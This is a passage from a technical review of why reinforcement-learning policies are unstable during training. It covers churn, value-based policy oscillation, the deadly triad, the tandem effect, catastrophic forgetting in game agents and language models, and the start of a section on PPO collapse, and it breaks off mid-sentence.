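Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy an expert's recorded actions from a fixed dataset, so researchers can use it to study this sensitivity without reinforcement learning's changing data. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 900 recordings of an expert controlling a two-legged walker, then tested one of them after every update during part of its training. Its return varied by more than 50% of the maximum, while its error in predicting the expert's actions varied by less than 1% of that error's range.

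Neither an unlimited supply of fresh recordings nor larger networks removed the swings. Larger batches, a faster reduction in the learning rate, and averaging the network's weights over many updates all reduced them. Block and colleagues therefore attribute the swings to the randomness of individual updates, which the walker's movement amplifies. A small error slightly changes the walker's posture, the network then acts from a less familiar posture, and the next error can be larger.

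They illustrate the effect with a simple model. Let μ be the ideal parameters. The training loss is ½‖θ − μ‖², which rises smoothly with distance from μ. The return is

*J*(θ) = −‖θ − μ‖² if ‖θ − μ‖ ≤ ε, and −*C* otherwise

where *C* is large. Random batches keep moving the parameters around μ. If they often stray further than ε, the policy repeatedly goes over a cliff in the return even though the loss hardly changes.

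The swings were much smaller for the simulated Ant and Humanoid, so more complex bodies do not necessarily lead to larger swings. Block and colleagues also report that the effect seems weaker when an agent learns by interacting with its environment. In a small trial, they found even a little extra data on recovering from errors reduced the swings considerably.

Text generation can diverge in a similar way. A small language model trained on children's stories continued the same opening after each update in a series, always choosing the most likely next word. For nine updates, the boy and dog in the story fought over a ball. After the next update they shared it, and four updates later they were fighting again. The example shows that small parameter changes can redirect a long output, but not how often this happens in reinforcement learning, because this model was learning to predict text.

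Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, give a mathematical account of this sensitivity. In a chaotic system, two trajectories that start close together separate roughly in proportion to e^(λ*t*), where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. Discounting meanwhile multiplies the reward at step *t* by γ*ᵗ*. If λ is below −log γ, discounting shrinks the differences faster than they grow, and a small change in the policy has a proportionately small effect on the return. If λ is above −log γ, the strongest general guarantee is

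|*R*(θ′) − *R*(θ)| ≤ *K*‖θ′ − θ‖^α, with α = −log γ / λ

for θ′ close to θ and some constant *K*. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1. Making the parameter change 1,000 times smaller then only halves the bound on the change in return. The return can be *fractal*, meaning that it stays jagged however closely one looks, and a policy-gradient method then has no true gradient to estimate.

In experiments, the return was smooth for an inverted pendulum but rough for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with chaotic motion. For a hopper, the return curve was almost straight at a discount factor of γ = 0.8 and extremely irregular at γ = 0.99.

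These experiments may not represent trained policies well, because Wang and colleagues drew the parameters at random. A good controller can keep nearby trajectories close together, as the upright hopper gait seems to do. The theory also assumes that episodes never end. If episodes are finite and the physics is smooth, the return changes smoothly with the parameters, although it can be very steep. For example, a deviation that grows exponentially at a rate of λ = 0.1 per step becomes about 22,000 times larger in 100 steps.

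### Can training avoid fragile policies?

Rahn and colleagues tried rejecting updates that led to fragile policies. Before accepting a TD3 update, their procedure sampled the post-update returns of the new policy and averaged the worst of them. If this average was too far below the old policy's, the procedure undid the update. After 40 steps, the procedure had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 training had. However, it requires a lot of computation because every decision involves many trial updates and test episodes.

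*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) describes two methods that need no extra test episodes. PPO weights each action by its *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action was than the critic expected. Both methods replace the usual critic, which predicts an average return, with one that predicts a distribution of returns. One method then subtracts a multiple of the distribution's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are, from the advantage. The other subtracts the distribution's skewness, a measure of its asymmetry.

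The table gives the standard deviation of post-update returns, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | PPO | Update rejection | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty cut the spread by about 75% in Walker2D and Hopper but increased it by more than half in HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps when the critic's values poorly predict the returns after an update. The correlation between these values and the returns was 0.74 in HalfCheetah and between 0.20 and 0.50 in the other tasks, which fits this explanation, but four tasks are too few to establish it.

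It is also unclear why the method works. In the published formula, the penalty depends only on the state, so it lowers the advantage of every action there by the same amount. In a plain policy gradient, such a term doesn't change the average update, so the benefit would have to come from another part of PPO or from a change in the noise. A smaller standard deviation also doesn't guarantee fewer crashes, because both unusually good and unusually bad outcomes increase it.

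### Is churn mostly harmless?

An agent can keep playing Pong perfectly while 5% of its preferred actions change at every update, which suggests that most churn does no harm. Many decisions in a game have no effect on the result, such as a move made long before the ball arrives. Schaul and colleagues examined this in Catch, a game small enough to calculate the true value of every action. Late in training, churn occurred mostly in states where several actions were equally good, and it became increasingly rare where the choice mattered.

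Churn can even help an agent explore. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time so that it keeps trying alternatives. When Schaul and colleagues removed this noise after the first 2% of training, the agent still learned well in many games, because churn kept changing which actions it chose and so gave it varied experience. Choosing actions with the target network, which changed only once every 7,500 updates, removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour and sometimes reduced performance. When they combined the two changes, performance collapsed in most games.

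Agents don't necessarily need as much churn as they have. Most of the exploration benefit remained when actions were chosen by a separate copy of the network that changed only about once every 1,000 updates. Churn also wasn't always enough to replace random actions, since R2D2 did worse without them in about half of the games.

Tang and Berseth found that reducing churn often improves learning. They penalised changes to the network's outputs on a batch of data separate from the one used for the update. The penalty raised PPO's average return in most of the control tasks they tried. On Ant, with networks four times the usual width, it raised the average final return from about 3,000 to 4,900. These returns are averaged over several seeds, so they don't show whether individual policies lost good behaviour less often.

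Low churn isn't a reliable sign of a healthy policy. Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN on the game Freeway with three seeds. Two collapsed to a score of zero, and these had much less churn than the successful one.

A changed decision lowers the return when the new action is clearly worse or starts a chain of errors, as in the walking tasks. Normally the agent then sees the bad result and can learn from it. In the experiment with a frozen data source, the learner started as a copy of a strong policy but never saw the results of its own new choices. Its performance became unstable and sometimes collapsed.

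A property that doesn't affect the reward has no such protection. When the delivery robot's two routes are equally long, the true action gap at the junction is zero, so an update on data from anywhere in the building can send it over the carpet. The owner would count this as a loss event, but switching back would not increase the robot's reward.

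## Why do value-based methods alternate between good and bad policies?

A value-based method chooses actions by comparing their estimated values, but it fits those estimates mainly to the situations its current policy encounters, so its estimates for the alternatives can be badly wrong. If it switches to an overrated alternative, it learns that alternative's true value, but the same updates can distort its estimates for the policy it just left. The method may then switch back and forth indefinitely.

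### Evaluate, then pick the best-rated action

*Policy iteration* is the idealised procedure behind most value-based methods. It evaluates the current policy by calculating the value of every state under it, then improves the policy by choosing the action in each state with the highest reward plus next-state value, and repeats these two steps. If every state's value is exact, no new policy is worse than the last, and the procedure ends at an optimal one.

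*Approximate policy iteration* replaces the exact values with estimates *v̂*(*s*; θ), which depend on a limited set of parameters θ. In the version that Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, analyse, the evaluation step chooses θ to minimise

Σ μ_π(*s*) [*v̂*(*s*; θ) − *v*_π(*s*)]²

where *v*_π(*s*) is the true value of state *s* under the policy π, and μ_π(*s*) is the fraction of time that π spends there. A state that the policy never visits has zero weight, so its estimate can be almost anything. But the improvement step considers actions that the policy doesn't currently take, and these often lead to such states.

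### Two policies that keep replacing each other

Young and Sutton show the consequences in a task with five states. The agent starts at A and goes either left, through B and then D, or right, through C and then E. The left path gives rewards of −1 and then +1, for a return of 0, and the right path gives −1 and then +3, for a return of 2. The true values are therefore 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. However, the agent has one estimate for both B and E and another for both C and D.

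| Current policy | Estimate for B and E | Estimate for C and D | Best-rated next move from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | Right, to C |
| Right | 3 | 2 | Left, to B |

When the agent goes right, it learns that E is worth 3, which also raises its estimate for B to 3. Left now looks better, so the agent switches to going left. It then learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth 1, which makes right look better, and the cycle starts again. The estimates are correct for every state on the current path, so the training error is zero after each evaluation.

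Going right earns more reward in this task, and the agent discovers that going left was a mistake. But as it relearns to go right, it raises its estimate for B again, so it goes left again.

Changing the order of the rewards while keeping each path's total the same produces other patterns. With +1 then −1 on the left and +3 then −1 on the right, each policy looks best under its own estimates, and the agent can stay on the worse path permanently. With +1 then −1 on the left and −1 then +3 on the right, the left path looks better whichever path the agent has just evaluated, so an agent that starts with the optimal policy switches to the worse one and stays there. When Young and Sutton ran Q-learning on this variant, it initially moved towards the better policy, then suddenly switched to the worse one.

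In the original task, actor-critic agents settled on a mixture of left and right instead of alternating, because they can change their action probabilities gradually. The two shared estimates are equal when each move has a probability of one half, which gives an average return of 1, half of what the agent could earn. REINFORCE avoids all three problems because it follows the gradient of the return and does not need value estimates to choose a direction.

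### The greedy partition and chattering

A *greedy policy* always takes the best-rated action. The *greedy partition* divides the space of possible parameters into regions that each produce one greedy policy. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, define the region for a policy *a* as

𝒫ₐ = {θ : *a*(*s*) = argmax_*b* φ(*s*, *b*)ᵀθ for every state *s*}

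where φ(*s*, *b*) is a list of features describing action *b* in state *s*, and its product with θ is the estimated value.

In the five-state task, let θ₁ be the estimate for B and E, and θ₂ the estimate for C and D. The agent goes left if θ₁ is larger and right if θ₂ is larger, so the policy changes at the line θ₁ = θ₂. Evaluating the left policy moves the parameters to (0, 1), where the agent goes right. Evaluating the right policy moves them to (3, 2), where it goes left. The parameters jump back and forth across the line, causing *policy oscillation*.

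Now suppose the agent takes small steps that shrink over time. On either side of the line, the updates push the parameters towards the other side, so the parameters zigzag along the line and converge to (1.5, 1.5). Even a tiny step can cross the line and change the policy, so the return keeps switching between 0 and 2. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) uses the term *chattering* for a policy that oscillates while the parameters converge. Two checkpoints can therefore have almost identical parameters while only one of them has the desired behaviour.

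Oscillation can occur even when the agent can represent the optimal values exactly. Gopalan and Thoppe ran a version of DQN with linear estimates on a task with two states and two actions. Three runs began with the same parameters and a nearly optimal policy. One converged to the optimal policy, one converged to a worse policy, and one alternated between two suboptimal policies. In another task, their analysis shows that Q-learning always approaches the worst of the four possible deterministic policies.

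### What the error bound leaves open

There is a guarantee for approximate policy iteration, but it is weak. If the evaluation error is at most δ in every state, Bertsekas gives the following limit on how far the policies can eventually remain below the optimal value:

2γδ / (1 − γ)²

If the policies converge, the limit improves to 2γδ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the general limit is 1,980 and the limit for convergent policies is 19.8. The delivery robot earns at most 50 points per episode, so the general limit does not rule out alternating forever between perfect deliveries and none at all. Bertsekas notes that results in practice are often much better than these limits, but the policies in a cycle are not guaranteed to be good.

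The condition on δ is also hard to meet. Chandrashekar and Bhatnagar (2018) point out in *Approximate dynamic programming with (min, +) linear function approximation* that the bound requires a limit on the largest error in any state, while ordinary least-squares fitting controls only an average. In the five-state task, the visit-weighted average error is zero, but the largest error is 3.

One proposed remedy changes the evaluation step. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, choose each new estimate *f*′ as far as possible from the previous estimate *f*, subject to

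*T*_π *f*′ ≥ *f*′ ≥ *f*

Here *T*_π *f*′ is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action under the current policy. If the initial estimate satisfies a similar condition, the estimates never decrease and never exceed the policy's true values. The policy's return can still fall, but not below a lower bound that never decreases. But this bound may be low, and the proof requires the constraints to hold exactly for every state and action. In the paper's experiments with neural networks on simulated robots, the estimates were often, but not always, close to this ideal.

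### When the estimates themselves diverge

In the examples so far, the estimates stay within a fixed range while the policy changes. Estimates can also grow without limit when three ingredients combine: function approximation, where states share parameters; *bootstrapping*, where the learning targets depend on the agent's own estimates; and off-policy data. Sutton and Barto named this combination the *deadly triad*, and van Hasselt, Doron and Strub (2018) investigate it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*.

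*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows how this works with a two-state example. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, every reward is zero and γ = 0.99, so the correct value of both states is zero. Suppose a single parameter θ gives the estimate θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2, and θ starts at 1. The first update at state 1 has a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which is above the current estimate of 1, so it raises θ. This also raises the estimate for state 2, and therefore the next target for state 1. With a step size of 0.1, each update at state 1 multiplies θ by 1.098, and after 50 updates θ exceeds 100.

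Updates at state 2 reduce θ, but only by 0.4% each. An agent that follows the policy spends nearly all its time in state 2, so these small reductions outweigh the increases from state 1. θ diverges when off-policy data contain both states equally often. Removing either of the other ingredients also prevents divergence here. If each state had its own estimate, an update at state 1 wouldn't affect state 2, and if the targets were actual returns, they would all be zero.

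Sources disagree about whether divergence requires all three ingredients. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that any two are safe together, and that the backgammon program TD-Gammon succeeded with bootstrapping and a neural network because it learned on-policy, from its own current play. *Learning to Play* (2026), however, cites an example of divergence with on-policy learning. Combining all three does not always cause failure either, since DQN does so and still learned to play many Atari games, as van Hasselt and colleagues note.

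### A successful policy followed by a bad one

If bootstrapping were the main cause of instability, removing it should make training reliable. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, tested this prediction on cart-pole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. They started with a standard method that repeatedly fits a small neural network to bootstrapped targets, then replaced those targets with returns calculated by simulating the current policy, first with a learned model of the cart and finally with its true equations of motion and rewards.

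Each change made training more reliable, but sudden failures persisted. Even with the true equations, an average of only 28% of the 100 iterations produced a successful policy. A policy counted as successful if it balanced the pole for at least 5,000 steps from all 1,000 test positions. In one run, the policy was successful at iteration 18 and failed completely at iteration 19.

The researchers then saved the targets from each of the first 20 iterations and fitted 100 new networks to each set, changing only the random seed. The resulting policies varied widely in performance at nearly every iteration. Neither training error nor validation error (the error on data held back from training) predicted which policies would be good.

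Wissmann and colleagues attribute this to jumps in the true Q function. Two almost identical pole angles could have clearly different values, and the network smoothed over the difference, which sometimes changed the action with the higher estimated value. The jumps also appeared for a policy that always pushed left, so they did not depend on an unusual learned policy. The jumps resemble the jagged returns that Wang and colleagues found in chaotic systems.

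The plots make this explanation plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes. All 20,000 training examples came from a random policy, which may rarely have visited the states that matter for balancing well. Poor coverage of those states could also have contributed to the failures.

### Training a strong policy on its own data

Limited coverage can damage a policy even when the data come from a near-perfect copy of it. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of DoubleDQN agents on Atari games. In each pair, an active agent played and learned as usual, while a passive agent learned from the same batches in the same order but never chose actions. The two networks differed only in their initial parameters, yet the passive agent generally performed much worse. The researchers call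 this the *tandem effect*.

In a stricter test, the passive agent started as a copy of a strong policy and learned only from data that the frozen original generated. Its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Schaul and colleagues later adapted this test to study churn.

Bootstrapping did not cause the failure, although it did make overestimates larger. The copy failed just as badly when it learned the values of the fixed policy's actions, and even when it learned directly from the returns that policy obtained. In the original tandem setup, giving the passive agent the active agent's targets closed only a small part of the gap between the two agents.

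Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the problem to extrapolation. A strong policy rarely takes actions it rates as inferior, so its data contain little evidence about them. Training on the common actions also changes the value estimates for the rare ones, and one of these estimates may eventually become the highest. An agent that generates its own data would then try that action and correct the estimate, but a copy trained only on another agent's data cannot.

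If this account is right, a little of the passive agent's own experience should help, and it did. When 10–20% of its training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. Making the active agent act more randomly also helped, because its data then covered more actions. Training only the last layer of the passive agent's network helped too, because it left less room for faulty extrapolation.

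A good policy in ordinary training therefore depends on continual self-correction. Training a good checkpoint further on a large dataset of its own behaviour may destroy that behaviour. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed dataset. This goes beyond their evidence, which comes from value-based agents in games and simple control tasks. Earlier researchers had successfully trained agents on a fixed set of 200 million transitions from a full training run. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size and diversity explain this success, and in their own tests a larger replay buffer delayed the decline.

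### Do the small examples explain deep networks?

The five-state task produces oscillation because states that need different values share one estimate. To test whether a neural network could do the same, Young and Sutton gave each state its own range of inputs and trained DQN agents with a single hidden layer. The policy oscillated when the network had two hidden units, too few to represent all the values at once, but converged to good performance when it had four.

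Modern networks have millions of parameters, and Schaul and colleagues expect that theirs can represent the value of any policy reasonably well. They therefore doubt that this kind of oscillation explains policy churn. They suggest instead that individual updates move the network across boundaries in the greedy partition, often into a region whose policy earns the same return.

Young and Sutton offer two reasons why the problem could still affect large networks. Future tasks may be too complex for any network to represent fully, and even a network with spare capacity never fits its values perfectly in practice. The tandem experiments support the second reason, since large networks were unreliable for actions their data rarely covered. Size alone doesn't predict how serious the problem is, because on cart-pole the tandem effect was smaller in wider networks but larger in deeper ones.

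Schaul and colleagues' objection also concerns churn, not alternating returns. A churn rate doesn't show whether the agent later goes back to an earlier policy. A deep network whose performance repeatedly rises and falls could be cycling among a few policies, as in the five-state task, or reaching a different bad policy each time. The returns would look much the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require comparing the policies' actions across successive dips.

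## Why does learning one part of a task erase another?

A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update that improves a policy in the states it currently visits can make it worse in others. Later updates can repair the damage if the policy still visits those other states, but if it has stopped visiting them, the damage can build up until the policy has lost the skill. Researchers call this catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting.

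### How shared parameters cause interference

Suppose two parameters control the delivery robot's steering. The robot turns by θ₁ + θ₂ at a doorway and by θ₂ at a desk, and the correct turn is 1 in both places. With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, it turns correctly at the doorway but not at the desk. If it then trains only at the desk, θ₂ rises to 1. The robot now turns correctly at the desk but turns by 2 at the doorway.

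The values θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1 would be correct in both places, and the robot would learn them if it trained on a mixture of doorways and desks. Its network could represent both skills, so it lost the first for lack of data. In Young and Sutton's five-state task, by contrast, no setting of the parameters gave every state its true value.

Real agents can also lose skills that their networks have the capacity to hold. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that switched at random among four tasks after every episode. After 2 million training steps, or about 500,000 per task, their success rates were similar to those of agents trained on a single task.

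Reinforcement learning can separate the data in this way even within a single task. An agent has to finish the first level of a game before it can practise the second, and a change in its policy may stop it from reaching places it used to visit. The reward may support the skills for both levels, but training only corrects mistakes in situations the agent encounters.

### The Memento experiment

Researchers had generally treated each Atari game as a single task. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested whether learning one part of a game interferes with another. They began with Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a series of rooms. Their agent, a version of Rainbow (an improved DQN) with an exploration bonus, stopped improving at a score of 6,600. Its replay buffer contained experience from beyond that point, so the plateau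 wasn't caused by a failure to explore.

The researchers then copied the agent's network to create a second agent, which they called Memento. It started every episode from the position where the original agent had stopped making progress. The two agents had separate parameters, so learning about later rooms could not damage the original agent's play in earlier ones. The Memento agent reliably passed the plateau and reached a maximum score of 14,500. A second agent that started with random parameters, instead of a copy of the original's, also passed the plateau.

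Fedus and colleagues repeated the test on the full set of Atari games. They took a recorded game from each trained agent's buffer and started the Memento agent at the earliest point where the score reached its maximum. The median improvement over the original agent was 25% for Rainbow and 17% for DQN, and about three-quarters of the games improved for both.

Extra training and twice as many parameters don't explain the gain from using an old and a new agent together. Training Rainbow for twice as long raised the median score by only 3.3%. Doubling the network's capacity raised it by 7.4% according to the paper's main text, but not at all according to the appendix.

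The Memento agent also had a narrower task because it always started from the same position, which may explain some of the 25% gain. With varied starting positions, the median gain fell to 11.9%, although a larger share of games improved.

The Memento experiment measures stalled progress, which is only indirect evidence of damage to existing skills. To measure the damage more directly, Fedus and colleagues divided games into segments by score, trained Rainbow on one segment at a time and recorded how its value-prediction errors changed in the others. They kept the learning targets fixed during each measurement, so moving targets could not have caused the changes.

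| Game | Effect of training on one segment | Did the Memento agent improve much? |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Errors usually fell in the other segments | No |
| Q\*bert | Errors usually fell, but rose at the start of the game | No |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Errors rose in all the other segments examined | Yes |
| Breakout | Errors often rose, especially in earlier segments after training on later ones | Yes |

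A larger prediction error does not always change the agent's action, but the match between the two experiments supports interference as the cause of the plateaus.

A replay buffer should reduce forgetting by mixing old and new experience, but Rainbow samples transitions with large prediction errors more often. On Montezuma's Revenge, it trained almost entirely on the first segment at the beginning and later shifted back and forth between segments. Even with uniform sampling, the mixture can shift towards a new part of the game as the agent spends more time there.

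### Losing a skill before it is needed

Interference can also waste earlier training. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that already have useful skills when reinforcement learning on a new task begins. It divides the new task's states into *close* states, which the agent reaches easily from the start, and *far* states, which it can reach only through the close ones.

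In a *state coverage gap*, the policy performs well in far states but has not learned the close ones, and it loses its skill in the far states while learning them. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert and performs reasonably well in both kinds of state. But its small errors add up, so it rarely reaches the far states, and its behaviour there deteriorates as it trains on the close ones.

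An experiment in Montezuma's Revenge created a coverage gap by first training a policy only on Room 7 and the rooms after it. The policy was then trained with PPO on the whole game from the first room, and regularly tested in Room 7. Its success rate there fell considerably. After about 20 million steps, the agent began to reach Room 7 during training, and its success rate started to recover but did not return to its original level.

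NetHack, a game of exploration and combat in randomly generated dungeons, is an example of a cloning gap. The initial policy learned by copying 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based program. It scored just over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Further training with a form of PPO made the policy worse. Adding a method for retaining old skills raised the score to more than 10,000.

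They compared four such methods. Below, π\* is the initial policy, θ\* its parameters, and π_θ the policy in training.

| Method | How it retains skills | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with behavioural cloning | Penalises KL(π\* ‖ π_θ) on stored states from the earlier training | Old states and π\*'s action probabilities there |
| Kickstarting, a form of distillation | Penalises KL(π\* ‖ π_θ) on states the current policy visits | The old network |
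| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ\* − θᵢ)², where *F*ᵢ estimates how strongly the old policy depends on parameter *i* | The old parameters and the weights *F*ᵢ |
| Episodic memory | Keeps old data in the replay buffer | Old data and an off-policy algorithm |

On NetHack, kickstarting worked best, followed by behavioural cloning, while performance with elastic weight consolidation deteriorated after some training. In Montezuma's Revenge, kickstarting failed because it also made the agent imitate the initial policy in the early rooms, which that policy had never learned to handle. Behavioural cloning penalised departures from the initial policy only in states from the earlier training, so the agent could learn the early rooms while practising its old responses to the later ones.

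The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm with SAC on four successive tasks, starting from a policy that could do only the last two. With behavioural cloning as the retention method, the arm completed all four in 80% of episodes. Without a retention method, it learned about as slowly as an agent with no earlier training. Larger networks did not prevent the forgetting.

Some of the skills lost on NetHack may instead have been lost because the reward encouraged other behaviour, at least in the short term. One branch of the dungeon contains box-pushing puzzles that give no immediate reward but unlock useful equipment. The agent without a retention method stopped solving them and pursued quicker rewards. A penalty for forgetting can help, but Wołczyk and colleagues note that it can also preserve the faults of a poor initial policy.

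### Problems that a language model solves and then misses

A language model also uses one network for many different problems, so training on some of them may damage its answers to others. Li and colleagues measured how many benchmark questions a model answered correctly at some point during training but got wrong at the end. Their *temporal forgetting score* is

*P*_TFS = *P*_ECS − *P*_FT

where *P*_ECS is the percentage of questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly, and *P*_FT is the percentage that the final checkpoint answered correctly.

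The GRPO runs described earlier used three Qwen2.5 models and 4,000 mathematics problems. The researchers also trained the same models with supervised fine-tuning, using only the correct solutions generated by a larger model. Every checkpoint answered with its most likely next word at each step, so random sampling did not affect the results.

| Model and training | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
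|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 19.0% | 15.8% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 15.7% | 16.8% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 17.3% | 17.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised | 15.0% | 29.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 16.3% | 6.4% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supervised | 19.0% | 14.2% | 49.0% |

The paper's abstract describes these figures as shares of the final errors, but they are shares of all questions according to the formula. The shares of final errors are higher. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B got 26.2% of MATH-500 wrong, and an earlier checkpoint had solved about 60% of those questions.

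These scores don't necessarily measure lost ability. GPQA-Diamond's science questions each have four possible answers. If a run's eight checkpoints guessed independently, 65% of the questions would be answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at the end, which is more than any figure in the table. Lucky guesses are rarer on the other two benchmarks, which mostly require the model to write out an answer, but the score can still be high without any loss of ability if the model solves problems only some of the time. With a constant 50% chance of success at each checkpoint, the expected temporal forgetting score is also about 50%.

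### Correcting for lucky guesses

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for guessing when they compare a model before and after a whole stage of training. They count the share of questions that change from right to wrong, *F*, separately from those that change from wrong to right. With *k* possible answers and average accuracies *a* before training and *b* after it, they expect guessing to produce a right-to-wrong share of

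*F*_chance = [(1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1)] × (1 − *b*)

The first factor estimates the share of questions that the model originally got right by luck, and the second is the share it gets wrong afterwards. The corrected forgetting rate is *F* minus *F*_chance, or zero if the result is negative.

For example, suppose accuracy on four-choice questions falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of answers change from right to wrong. The expected share from guessing is (0.2/3) × 0.3, or 2%, so the corrected rate is 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its formula.)

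The correction assumes that, on each question, a model either always answers correctly or guesses evenly among the choices, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. It does not account for a model that has partly learned the answer and gets it right often but not always.

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to almost 30 combinations of models and training methods on 12 benchmarks. They grouped reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems because the two had similar effects. When this training started from a base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, forgetting was generally low, but it was moderate for factual knowledge and high for questions about culture. Performance in mathematics and logic improved greatly.

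One clear exception, a Qwen2.5 mathematics model trained with GRPO, got worse in many categories, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. A model whose answer changes from right to wrong may therefore still have the knowledge but no longer present its answer properly.

### Is it interference or random flicker?

Testing each checkpoint several times on the same problem can separate a real loss from random variation between right and wrong answers. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReSI-Math*, where they used GRPO to train language models that also read images. They trained on one mathematics problem at a time and recorded 16 attempts per problem at each checkpoint.

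After training on the first problem, the eight-billion-parameter model solved it in all 16 attempts. The researchers then trained it on a second problem. At the next checkpoint, 50 steps later, it solved the first problem in 10 of 16 attempts. A drop this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the success rate had not changed. Over 14 checkpoints, the number of successful attempts stayed between 8 and 12 and averaged 10.

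The initial drop is consistent with interference, and the later variation is no larger than chance would produce at a constant success rate of 10 in 16. With one attempt per checkpoint, the model would often have appeared to lose and relearn the problem during this later period, although its ability was probably stable.

Liu and colleagues retested software tasks that they had dropped from training, and the results also point to a real loss. This loss could not show up in the training reward because their adjusted average counted every dropped task as solved.

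The nine-billion-parameter model forgot almost nothing, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the four-billion-parameter model lacked capacity to retain old skills while learning new ones. They did not test this by continuing to train the smaller model on the dropped tasks. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model, with two billion parameters, still solved its first problem in all 16 attempts throughout two later stages of training. Model size alone therefore doesn't predict which skills a model will lose.

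The same kind of loss can affect whole subjects. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that when models were trained with reinforcement learning on chat and then on mathematics, or in the reverse order, they typically got worse at the first subject.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe how this can happen with policy-gradient training. An update on answer *y* to problem *x* changes the probability of answer *y*′ to problem *x*′ by approximately

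Δ log π(*y*′|*x*′) ≈ η *A*(*x*, *y*) ∇log π(*y*|*x*) · ∇log π(*y*′|*x*′)

where *A* is the advantage. If the product of the gradients is negative, rewarding *y* makes *y*′ less likely. If it is positive, discouraging a wrong answer to one problem can also discourage a correct answer to another.

As training progressed, updates on some problems increasingly reduced the probability of correct solutions that the original model had produced for others. Single-attempt accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps the model was less likely than the original to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts. With so many attempts, flicker is unlikely to explain this drop. However, the model's answers may also have become less varied, which would lower the 256-attempt score even without interference between problems.

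### When do lost skills return quickly?

A skill can return without further training if the model still has the knowledge but fails to express it. Harmon and colleagues found that a language model specialised in programming sometimes added code to its answers to ordinary questions, which made the answers hard to extract. A few examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The finding comes from further pretraining on code, not from reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning.

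Recovery is slower when training has changed the behaviour more deeply. Wołczyk and colleagues tracked the robot arm's ability to push an object around a wall. After 100,000 steps of training on the whole sequence, its success rate on this part had fallen to zero, although the policy still assigned high probabilities to some of the original actions. By 500,000 steps, the original actions had become less likely in every recorded situation. The robot eventually learned to push the object again, but these probabilities did not return to their earlier level, so it had learned a different way of doing the task.

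Relearning a skill can also damage skills learned after it. After the third stage of training, Cui and colleagues retrained the eight-billion-parameter model on its first problem, and its successes rose from 11 out of 16 to 16. But its combined score on four related problems it had mastered in the meantime fell from 64 out of 64 to 23.

The robot with two steering parameters has the same difficulty. After training at the desk, both parameters are 1. Retraining only at the doorway lowers each to 0.5, which corrects the doorway turn but makes the desk turn too small. Another round at the desk raises θ₂ back to 1, and the doorway turn becomes 1.5. The doorway error is now half as large as it was after the first round at the desk, and it halves again with each further pair of rounds. Cui and colleagues retrained their model on the first problem only once, so it is unknown whether repeated retraining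 would shrink the damage in the same way.

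## Why do long policy-gradient runs collapse?

Policy-gradient runs can improve for a long time and then collapse, even though methods such as PPO are meant to limit how far each batch of data moves the policy. In control agents, this limit fails when the network no longer represents different states distinctly. In language models, runs can also collapse because of small numerical errors, less varied answers, or biased value estimates.

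### What PPO's clipping limits

PPO collects a batch of data with its current policy, π_old, and then makes several updates on that batch. For each action in the batch, it calculates the *probability ratio*

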